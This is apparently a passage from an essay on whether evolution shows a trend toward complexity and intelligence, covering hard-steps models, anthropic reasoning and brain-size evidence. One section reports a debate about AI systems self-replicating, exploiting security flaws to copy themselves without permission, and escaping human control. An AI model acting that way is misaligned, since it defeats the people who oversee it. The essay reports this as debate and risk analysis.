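Szostak's case is unusually simple. For most systems, nobody can list every possible combination, let alone measure how well each one works, and Hazen admits that the calculation is impossible even for a single cell. The physicist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she saw no way to test the law objectively. Hazen replied that a rough sense of a quantity can be enough, just as engineers can steer spacecraft through the asteroid belt without calculating every orbit.

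The law is also nearly true by definition. High performers are rarer than low ones, so any process that keeps better performers will end up with rarer combinations. Functional information can also rise while complexity, measured by parts, falls. A tapeworm lineage that loses its gut may gain functional information for life in an intestine, because few possible bodies would do as well there.

In a letter to the journal that published the law, Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that complexity evolves like any other trait, and that the law does not account for how common simple things remain. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that some systems, such as atoms and minerals, seem to have a limit that their complexity may approach but never exceed. They wrote that life is perhaps the only known system without such a limit.

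Wong and colleagues extend the law to computer code. Training an AI model seems to meet its conditions, since a model has an enormous number of possible settings and training favours those that perform better. But the law applies only to the function under selection, so a program that improves only at chess would satisfy it as well as one that improves at everything. The law also gives no rate of increase, and its proponents accept that the process can stall, as mineral evolution does when a planet freezes.

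In *Beyond the Second Law*, Lineweaver (2025) argues that living things tend to produce entropy at a rising rate. The second law of thermodynamics requires only that total entropy tend to rise, and Lineweaver stresses that it does not determine how fast. He therefore faults Hazen for writing that complex patterns speed up the loss of usable energy "as mandated by the second law".

Lineweaver finds that the hypothesis fails for the universe as a whole. Entropy rose fastest in the first instant after the Big Bang, and next fastest between 11 and 9 billion years ago, when giant black holes were forming fastest. He then restricts the hypothesis to life, which can evolve new ways to tap energy, as it did with photosynthesis. He uses this version to explain why lineages become simpler as well as more complex. He estimates that a dozen species have become simpler parasites for every complex many-celled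 organism, and each parasite opens another route for energy.

The evidence is mostly qualitative, and Lineweaver describes the attempt to measure the effect as a work in progress. He suggests an experiment on bacteria that can digest only glucose. Researchers would give them more glucose than they need, along with lactose and sucrose. If entropy production tends to rise even without natural selection, the bacteria should evolve to use the other sugars too. But a strain that could digest them might grow faster, and then natural selection would explain the result.

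He extends the pattern to human technology, from fire to nuclear reactors, and speculates that new sources of energy could free AI from limits on its power supply. But entropy production is a poor guide to intelligence, since a forest fire also produces a great deal of entropy and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Complexity can also fall while entropy keeps rising, as when cream poured into coffee forms intricate swirls that vanish as it mixes. The forecaster Theodore Modis expects the complexity of human affairs to peak and decline in a similar way.

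### How engineering differs from evolution

Even a cause that acts on both organisms and machines may affect them differently, because engineers can look ahead. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that technological applications "take us way beyond Darwinism". Natural selection cannot preserve a harmful change for the sake of a later benefit. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm or served for display long before any animal flew with them. Engineers can build a prototype that fails, find out why, and go through several useless versions before they reach a good one.

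Engineers also copy features from one design to another. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, so bats could not borrow feathers from birds and had to evolve their own wings. A company can combine one firm's chip with another's software, and copy a trained AI model onto thousands of machines without retraining it. Eörs Szathmáry and two co-authors have considered what would happen if AI systems themselves began to evolve. Such systems could inherit traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The pace of biological evolution is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology can change.

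Engineers can also choose simplicity. A jet engine has far fewer moving parts than the large piston engines it replaced in airliners. In 2017 researchers at Google created the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, by dropping the recurrent connections that earlier language models relied on. Later models have far more adjustable numbers than the recurrent ones, so whether AI has become more complex depends on whether one counts parts or kinds of part. Lineages lose parts too, but nobody can redesign a whole class of animals because a simpler plan works better.

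The cause Kurzweil emphasises, feedback between stages, is much easier to find in engineering than in biology. Engineers use existing computers to design new chips. In the history of life, the long pause between the two great jumps in maximum size counts against steady feedback. The strongest evidence for Kurzweil's mechanism therefore comes from technology, and extending it back to the first cells adds little support.

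Some researchers think AI could still become subject to something like natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is closer to dog breeding. They argue that the more that intelligent agents direct a process towards traits they want, the less it resembles natural selection, and that people may want docile AI. But Boudry concedes that developers may choose behaviour they like without fully understanding what produces it, as dog breeders did for thousands of years.

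### Whether AI is a major transition

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith set out the idea of major transitions in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their best-known criterion for a transition is that things that could once reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, for example, once lived on its own and now divides only inside other cells. McShea uses "machinification" for what happens to such parts as they lose autonomy. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also looked for new ways of storing and passing on information, which is why their list of transitions includes language.

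In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI might become a single evolutionary individual. They suggest that selection could begin to act on the two together as they grow more dependent on each other (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). Their main precedent is the merger of two microbes that led to the cell with a nucleus.

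By the reproductive criterion, people and AI have not yet become a new kind of individual. People have children without AI, and companies copy their models regardless of whether the users have children. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives a more exact test, in which the combination of person and AI would itself have to reproduce, its offspring would have to resemble it, and some combinations would have to leave more offspring than others. In an analysis he calls speculative, he distinguishes three ways AI might become involved in such a transition.

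In the first, AI systems influence human evolution without reproducing. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. Companies retrain and update them and people adapt to them, but no combination of person and model has offspring. In the second, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some of these lineages form lasting partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines devices for children that receive algorithms copied from their parents' devices. If families with some kinds of AI had more surviving children than others, selection could act on people and their AI together. Passing down a phone would not be enough unless its contents affected how many descendants a family had.

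Rainey warns that people might not be in charge of such a combination. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the cell's power supply and lost most of its genes. Having made AI would not protect people, because selection generally does not depend on where the parts came from.

AI has a better claim to be a transition if a new way of storing and passing on information is enough. But writing and printing would then qualify too, and calling AI a transition would do little to help predict what comes next. The known transitions also had different causes. Cells with nuclei came from a merger of unrelated microbes, multicellular organisms came from related cells staying together, and language arose in neither way. Past transitions are therefore weak evidence that another is due.

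Szathmáry thinks AI could bring a major evolutionary transition by a different route. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems copy themselves in open environments and selection acts without human control. They expect deception and parasitism in ecosystem scenarios, because cheats evolve even among very simple self-copying programs. In these scenarios, AI would replace or dominate people rather than merge with them. That would be a momentous change in what evolves, but it would not meet the criterion that once-independent individuals can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

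Breeding might not stay safe either. Farmers could select for milk or wool without making animals harder to control, whereas developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI system escape control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry replied that AI is further from uncontrolled evolution than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. He argued that selection alone does not make a system selfish, and that the outcome depends on which traits it rewards and who decides what gets copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so without permission by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but think it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Their warning relies mainly on what present systems can do and how evolution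 works in general, and does not appeal to a trend towards complexity. Boudry still considers the danger more distant, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

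## Observer selection and the hard-steps model

Biologists and physicists proposed all these causes to explain a record in which one branch led to the people who study it. If such branches are rare, the record could mislead us about how life usually evolves, however carefully palaeontologists measure it. The argument's third premise is that the record does not mislead us in this way.

### Bostrom's objection

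Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before it produces anyone who could wonder about its origin. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. We should therefore expect to see a past like ours whether life's prospects are good or terrible. Bostrom concludes that our past does not support the belief that the rise of higher organisms is close to inevitable, which is the first of Wright's three claims in *Nonzero*.

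Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the objection precise. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that observers evolve on 90 per cent of planets with life under an optimistic hypothesis, and on 0.1 per cent under a pessimistic one. It is tempting to reason that Earth produced observers, and that this was 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 times more likely under the optimistic hypothesis. But anyone who does this sum is already on a planet that produced observers. For them, the probability of that evidence is 1 under both hypotheses:

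likelihood ratio = 1 / 1 = 1

The odds therefore stay where they were.

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared treating life on Earth as evidence that life is common to a bad investigation of wheat missing from a barn. If an ordinary mousetrap catches a mouse, that is no evidence that mice rather than rats took the wheat, because the trap could hardly have caught a rat. Similarly, life on Earth can't help us decide whether life is common or rare on habitable planets, because the first planet we could examine was bound to be our own. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be evidence that life is common.

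The objection rules out only evidence of things that had to happen for observers to exist. The small model used earlier for passive and driven trends illustrates this. Suppose that only lineages that have reached a complexity of 5 can produce historians. After four steps, one lineage in sixteen has reached 5 in the fair model, where increases and decreases are equally likely, compared with about one in three in the biased model. In both models, every historian finds four increases and no decreases among their ancestors, so this ancestry can't help them tell which model is true. They can learn more from the other lineages, because far more of those are still at the minimum in the fair model.

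Observer selection does not bias the fossil evidence from crustacean limbs and turtle shells, because no crab or turtle is our ancestor. The evidence from mammal backbones is partly open to this bias. Our ancestors include early cynodonts, where Jones and colleagues placed the first shift towards greater complexity, but most of the 1,136 species that Li and colleagues counted are on other branches. The rise in nesting is the clearest in the whole record, but observer selection could easily have produced it. The cell with a nucleus arose once, as far as anyone knows, and we descend from it, so observers made of such cells would find it in their past however unlikely it was.

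Echolocation is a clear example of evidence that survives observer selection, since people could have evolved without bats. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, consider someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. After finding it on Earth, that person should think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

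Even evidence from other lineages is limited, because bats, crabs and turtles evolved on the same planet as us, one that has stayed habitable for about four billion years and built up oxygen in its air. If few planets do that, these lineages show only how evolution goes on those few.

### Carter's argument from timing

Carter thought the timing of our evolution was more informative than the fact that we evolved. When he wrote, astronomers estimated that the Sun would shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans had evolved roughly 5 billion years into that period. He found it odd that these figures were so close, because he saw no direct connection between the pace of evolution, which depends on factors like mutation, and the Sun's lifetime, which depends on its fuel.

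His explanation concerns an unknown quantity, the average time that evolution would need to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like ours if the planet stayed habitable for ever. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can calculate this average from evolutionary theory, so it could be almost anything.
2. If it were far shorter than the Sun's life, we should have arrived while the Sun was young. We did not, and Carter could think of nothing that would have held us up.
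3. If it were about the same as the Sun's life, two unrelated processes would have matched by coincidence. Carter thought this much less plausible than the alternatives.
4. The average is therefore probably far longer than the Sun's life, and most planets like Earth never produce observers.
5. A few planets do so by luck, and they have to do it before their star fails. People on those planets will usually find that evolution took a good part of their star's life, as it did here.

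Step 3 depends on how widely someone spreads their initial beliefs. Suppose they give equal weight to each power of ten from a million to 100 trillion years. Only an eighth of their belief then falls between 1 and 10 billion years, so a match with the Sun's lifetime looks like a coincidence. Someone with good biological reasons to think that evolution needs a few billion years to produce intelligent life would put most of their belief in that range, and Carter's conclusion would not follow.

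The date of our arrival is evidence against a fast process, but it doesn't limit how slow the process could be. Suppose our arrival depended on one chance event, and count only the planets where that event happens within 5.6 billion years. An arrival at about 4.5 billion years is 16 times less likely if the average wait is 1 billion years than if it is a trillion. But an average wait of a trillion trillion years fits the date just as well as a trillion does.

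### Counting the hard steps

Carter divided the emergence of intelligent observers into the changes it required. Some are almost certain to happen in the time available, and he called these easy. A hard step is a required change with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. His candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the development of the brain.

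Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years, once the step before it is complete. The chance that a single step happens by time t is then about λt. With two steps, the possible pairs of dates make up a square with sides of length t, and only the half of the square in which the dates come in the right order counts. The chance is therefore about λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, it is:

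P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

The chance of finishing all n hard steps grows as t to the power n, where t is the time available. A planet that lasts twice as long is four times as likely to finish two steps and 128 times as likely to finish seven.

The unknown rates cancel when we consider only the planets that finish all n hard steps before time T, when they become uninhabitable. Among these planets, the share that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, and the average time remaining is T/(n + 1). Earth has used about 4.5 billion of perhaps 5.6 billion habitable years, so t/T is about 0.80.

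| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish within 4.5 billion years | Average time left over (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

Estimates of the number of hard steps (n) have risen because estimates of how long Earth stays habitable (T) have fallen. Carter first allowed one or two hard steps, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about a billion years. In the model, more hard steps leave less time on average after the last one, so the shorter remaining time favours a larger n. Carter revised his estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Andrew Watson's best fit was four, and David Waltham found that as many as 12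 steps lay within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

The model also limits how much of evolution can have been luck. If there had been a hundred hard steps, only about one in three billion of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did. Most of the changes between cells and people must therefore have happened without extraordinary luck, even if a handful needed it.

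### Hanson's locks

If we observe only cases in which every step was completed in time, a step that took longer was not necessarily harder. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. With unlimited time, the results would show roughly which lock was which. But if each person has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed, the results are less informative. One successful set of times, in order of length, is 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but nobody could tell which of the other three belongs to the 100-hour lock.

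With a one-hour limit, a lock that takes 100 hours to open on average is almost as likely to open in the last minute as in the first, and so is a lock that takes a million years. Almost no one would open the million-year lock in time, but the few who did would take about as long on average as those who opened the 100-hour lock. Among people who open every lock, the average time left in the hour is also roughly the same as the average time spent on each hard lock.

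If Hanson is right, the early appearance of life on Earth is weak evidence that life starts easily, and the long wait for cells with nuclei doesn't show that they were harder to produce than the first cells.

The best-known candidates seem to fit the model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular as the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, many-celled animals, and our own species. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the table's figure of 0.9 billion for five steps. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model makes the gaps equal on average, but individual gaps should vary by about 0.8 billion years, and the real ones vary by only 0.2 to 0.4. Hanson and Watson also proposed even spacing as a test for candidates,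 so researchers may have kept the ones that passed it.

Even spacing conflicts with Kurzweil's account, in which each stage arrives faster than the last, but a modified hard-steps model can also produce acceleration. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds catastrophes that undo earlier steps. If catastrophes hit complex life harder than simple life, the steps come faster over time on planets where observers evolve. A planet that stays at a fragile stage for a long time will probably lose it, so the planets with observers are mostly those that got through such stages quickly. This kind of acceleration would come from selection, without any feedback between stages, and would give no reason to expect the next stage to come sooner.

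### How slow the steps could be

Most work on the model assumes that the steps are hard and estimates their number. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. In their main version, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction evolved 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence arose close to the present. They corrected for selection by dividing the probability of these dates by the probability that all the steps would finish before the planet became uninhabitable.

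A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, the spread of belief before seeing the evidence. In this one, each average waiting time could range from about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide to 10 billion billion years, with equal weight on each power of ten. Under this prior, there was an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth would have more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all four steps. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.03 per cent. The calculation also gave an 89 per cent probability that the chance was below 1 in 10²⁴, about one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe.

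Those dates rule out rapid steps. But the model fits them equally well whether the average wait is a thousand billion years or a million billion, so only the prior determines how much weight such long waits receive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit on the waits is arbitrary, and they calculated how low it would have to be to change the result. With three steps, they had to cap each average wait at about 40 billion years to put even 10 per cent of the probability on planets with better than a 1 in 10 chance.

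They consider such a cap unrealistic because a step could require a rare combination of many parts. As an analogy, a protein of 300 units can fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, far too many to search at random. Proteins in living things fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that do so, but there was no selection before life began. This shows that enormous waits are possible, but not that they deserve as much weight as the prior gives them. A chemist who found an easy route to life would be right to drop these long waits.

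Other discoveries could overturn the result. Evidence that a step happened twice independently would rule out an astronomically long wait for it. Many-celled life in general has already been ruled out in this way, because it arose more than 40 times. Evidence of life within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Earlier fossils of cells with nuclei would be much weaker evidence against the result, because even a date of 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an average wait of more than a trillion years.

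Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also make a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that can last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If conditions there were as good as here, a planet around such a star would be 200² = 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps. Most observers should then find themselves near red dwarfs. We orbit the Sun, so they predict that something makes red dwarf planets far worse places for complex life.

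### Explaining the record without hard steps

Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, February 2025) reject the reasoning that led Carter to propose hard steps. In step 2 of his argument, Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed our evolution, and they respond by pointing to the history of the Earth's air and oceans. They also question whether a change that happened only once must have been improbable.

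Some changes may look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. About 100 million years ago, a lineage of amoebae called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into something like a chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures light. The ancestors of plants did the same over a billion years ago. The older event led to more than 500,000 living species of land plant, while biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that supposedly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as we would expect if old evidence tends to disappear.

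A change can also happen only once because its first success prevents another. An established group may occupy the available living space and outcompete newcomers. It may also destroy the conditions in which it arose, which the astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and so ended the oxygen-free chemistry in which life began. Humans may have done something similar by driving the Neanderthals and other close relatives to extinction, though anthropologists still debate this.

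Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late in the Earth's history because the planet was not habitable for us until late. Judging from the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. If the air remains breathable for another 1.1 billion years, the Earth will have been habitable for humans for about 1.5 billion years in total, and we appeared a little over a quarter of the way through that period.

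If oxygen levels explain when we arrived, that weakens the case for hard steps more than it supports the idea that intelligence is likely. The date of our arrival stops being evidence that the steps were hard, and the evidence is again equally compatible with easy and hard ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of the model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates had. Faster steps became more plausible, but over 60 per cent of the probability remained on odds worse than 1 in 10¹². The rise in oxygen may itself have been lucky, in which case the hard steps would be geological. Mills and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim to have refuted Carter's model, though they think the rise probably needed only time once photosynthesis had evolved.

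They propose two ways to test the hard-steps model against their own. Biologists could find out whether each supposedly unique change happened only once and, if so, whether anything prevented a repeat. Astronomers could examine the air of Earth-like planets around other stars. If oxygen-rich air is common on older ones, the steps up to and including oxygen-releasing photosynthesis were probably not hard. Later steps would need separate evidence.

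Two papers from 2026 treat the reassessment as a serious alternative, and neither defends Carter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), on the genetic code, language and the possible barriers to intelligent life, presents Carter's reasoning alongside the model without hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) goes further. It discusses "grabby aliens", a model by Hanson and colleagues of civilisations that spread through space, and says that criticism of the model's assumption about evolution has reduced the model's impact. The paper's own model avoids such assumptions and has only three parameters.

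### Two ways to reason from being an observer

Bostrom's likelihood ratio of one depends on a principle, disputed among philosophers, about what people may conclude from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with an imaginary coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see the other rooms. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to say how the coin landed.

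Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some relevant group, called the reference class. Here the reference class is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number was certain if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Learning that your number is low therefore makes the odds 100 to 1 in favor of heads, a probability of 100/101.

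Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. A thousand people exist under tails and ten under heads, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms multiplies the odds of heads by 100, making the two equally likely.

The same comparison can be made with planets instead of rooms. Suppose a thousand planets have life, and intelligence evolves on 900 of them if it is easy and on one if it is hard. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption gives the same result as Bostrom's objection. Under either hypothesis, every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence raises the odds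 that intelligence is easy by a factor of 900, because there are 900 times as many civilisations like ours if it is. The naive calculation gave the same factor before Bostrom's correction.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case, in which intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is hard to evolve. Even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added this assumption to their model, it ruled out extremely slow steps.

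Many people will think this conclusion is too easy to reach, since it hardly depends on anything biologists could discover. The assumption has other odd consequences. Anyone who gives even slight credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that the assumption would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". They therefore set the assumption aside, while granting that their result fails if it is correct.

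One problem with the self-sampling assumption is that its results depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin toss includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, learning your number doesn't change the even odds. The assumption also supports the doomsday argument. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* frames this as whether our being among the first sixty billion people implies that probably no more than several trillion will ever live. If people are a random sample of everyone who will ever exist, finding ourselves so early would be surprising in a history with far more people. Several philosophers have adopted the self-indication assumption to escape that argument, because it gives longer histories extra weight from the start, which cancels the effect.

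On a first analysis, the self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence is fairly common but rarely spreads through space. It does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because if intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, and earlier ones might already have colonised the Earth. Intelligence might rarely spread because civilisations usually destroy themselves first, so someone who takes comfort from how often it evolves may also have to worry more about what happens to it next. Shulman and Bostrom note that this analysis is complicated by the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

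The self-indication assumption can't restore the premise that a persistent cause drove the rise. It favours hypotheses with many observers, whatever produced them, so a passive spread on a great many planets would satisfy it as well as a steady drive towards complexity would. To judge how hard intelligence was to evolve, someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption has to rely on evidence that observer selection does not guarantee, such as clever animals that are not our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom apply both assumptions when they ask how much engineers can learn about building intelligence from its evolution in humans.

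## The evolution of intelligence as evidence about building it

A forecast about AI needs a trend towards intelligence, which is narrower than a trend towards complexity. Corals, for example, gained a level of nesting but have no brains. Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for alien civilisations, thought the narrower trend exists too. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes his argument that brains have grown steadily more capable in every kind of animal, and that mass extinctions speed this up because clever animals are better at surviving them.

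### Relative brain size

Skulls fossilise and behaviour mostly doesn't, so most tests of this idea use the size of the brain. Large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever. To correct for this, the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison divided an animal's brain mass by the mass he would expect in a typical mammal of the same size, and called the result the encephalization quotient, or EQ. With masses in grams, a common version is:

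EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

By this formula, a 65-kilogram mammal should have a brain of about 194 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7. If people weighed half as much, their EQ would be about 11, even with the same brains.

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, compared more than 1,400 living and extinct mammals and found that shifts in relative brain size often came mainly from changes in body size. Large brains also evolved differently in different groups. Elephants became much heavier while their brains grew even faster, whereas dolphins became smaller than other toothed whales as their brains grew. Smaers and colleagues therefore doubt that relative brain size reliably indicates selection for intelligence.

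Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found another problem with the formula. It assumes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but across 1,504 mammal species the line bends, because brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large mammals than in small ones. They corrected for the bend and estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the family tree. If most changes had been increases, the species with the most total change since the common ancestor would have the largest brains. They found this pattern in only three orders: primates, rodents and carnivores. The trend was strongest in primates, whose brain mass rose on more than 80 per cent of branches while their body mass rose on fewer than 65 per cent.

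Drake's point about mass extinctions has weaker support. For *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues scanned the skulls of mammals that lived after the extinction of the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Relative brain size fell over the ten million years after the extinction because bodies grew faster than brains. It rose only later, in several groups independently, perhaps because competition had increased.

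More recent extinctions fit his idea better. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the Late Quaternary, when many of the largest mammals disappeared. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to survive. But human hunters may have caused many of those extinctions, so this result is a poor guide to extinctions before there were people.

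Brains of the same size can also contain very different numbers of neurons. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, assembled counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has about 164 million neurons, twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile. On average, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many as reptiles of the same body size. Kverková and colleagues traced these differences to only four major shifts in more than 300 million years. The shifts came with the first mammals, the first birds, the group of land birds that includes parrots, crows and owls, and the monkeys and apes. These widely spaced shifts look more like the steps that Jones and colleagues found in mammal backbones than like a steady push.

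Neuron counts are also an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reports that body size explains about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals.

### The growth of human brains

Brain volume roughly doubled between the earliest members of our genus, *Homo*, and late *Homo sapiens*. Researchers disagree about how this happened. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertainty about dates, body sizes and family relationships. In their results, brains grew within species, without jumps when new species appeared, and grew faster in later species. They note that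 this pattern fits a feedback between brains and culture, technology or language. This feedback is the closest parallel in the evolution of intelligence to Kurzweil's feedback between stages, but they inferred it from the shape of the trend and did not measure culture.

*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes a different pattern, which the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found in brain volumes. Long periods without change alternated with periods of increase, and the first increase began 2 million years ago.

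Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, found little sign of steady directional selection. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of change. For the measure that best captured the expansion of the braincase in our own lineage, a random walk received 96 per cent of the statistical support and steady directional selection less than 4 per cent. This result depends partly on the scoring method, which penalises models with more parameters. Directional selection fitted slightly better before the penalty. They also had only six successive groups to compare, the earliest represented by two specimens. With only five steps between groups, it is hard to distinguish weak selection from chance, and Hubbe and Harvati accept that selection may have acted in short bursts.

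Settling this dispute would not show whether intelligence tends to rise in general, because observer selection guarantees an increase among our own ancestors.

### Ranking animals by their noses

Lineweaver pointed out that McShea's warning about scales built around human features applies to any species. If biologists pick a trait because it is extreme today and trace it back through time, they will almost certainly find that it increased. Jerison's graph of EQ over 200 million years climbs towards humans, and Lineweaver drew a similar graph of relative nose length that climbs towards elephants. By the same method, the unusually small smell centres in human brains would suggest that life tends to lose its sense of smell.

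On Jerison's graph, most groups kept about the same EQ after they branched off from our lineage. Lineweaver calls the belief that they would otherwise have caught up with us the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which other apes take over once human civilisation has collapsed. The later study by Venditti and colleagues partly supports him, because it found no trend in most orders. But it did find trends in rodents and carnivores, which a bias towards the human lineage can't explain because they are not our ancestors.

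Among mammals, absolute adult brain size increased fastest on the branch that led to elephants, not the one that led to humans, according to *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*.

Lineweaver's graph of noses does not address the evidence that the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected in *Life's Solution* (2003). The book gathers cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight, and both cats and relatives of the marsupials evolved sabre teeth. Conway Morris thinks that the same designs keep evolving because few work well, and that something like human intelligence is one of those few.

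Lineweaver replied that these lineages are less independent than they look. Birds and humans last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, so they have evolved separately for less than a tenth of the history of life. They inherited the same neurons and many of the same regulatory genes, which he compares to a limited set of switches. Animals that flip the same switches will sometimes get the same result, even without any general pressure towards intelligence. He adds that heads evolved only once and that no other major branch of life has them, though he admits that the first animals with heads might have prevented heads from evolving again.

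His comparison of dolphins with people is less persuasive. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, he defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build a radio telescope. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building one, which shows that a large brain is not enough. But building one depends on culture and hands as much as on brains. People did not do it until the twentieth century, so by this definition our species lacked human-like intelligence for nearly all of its history.

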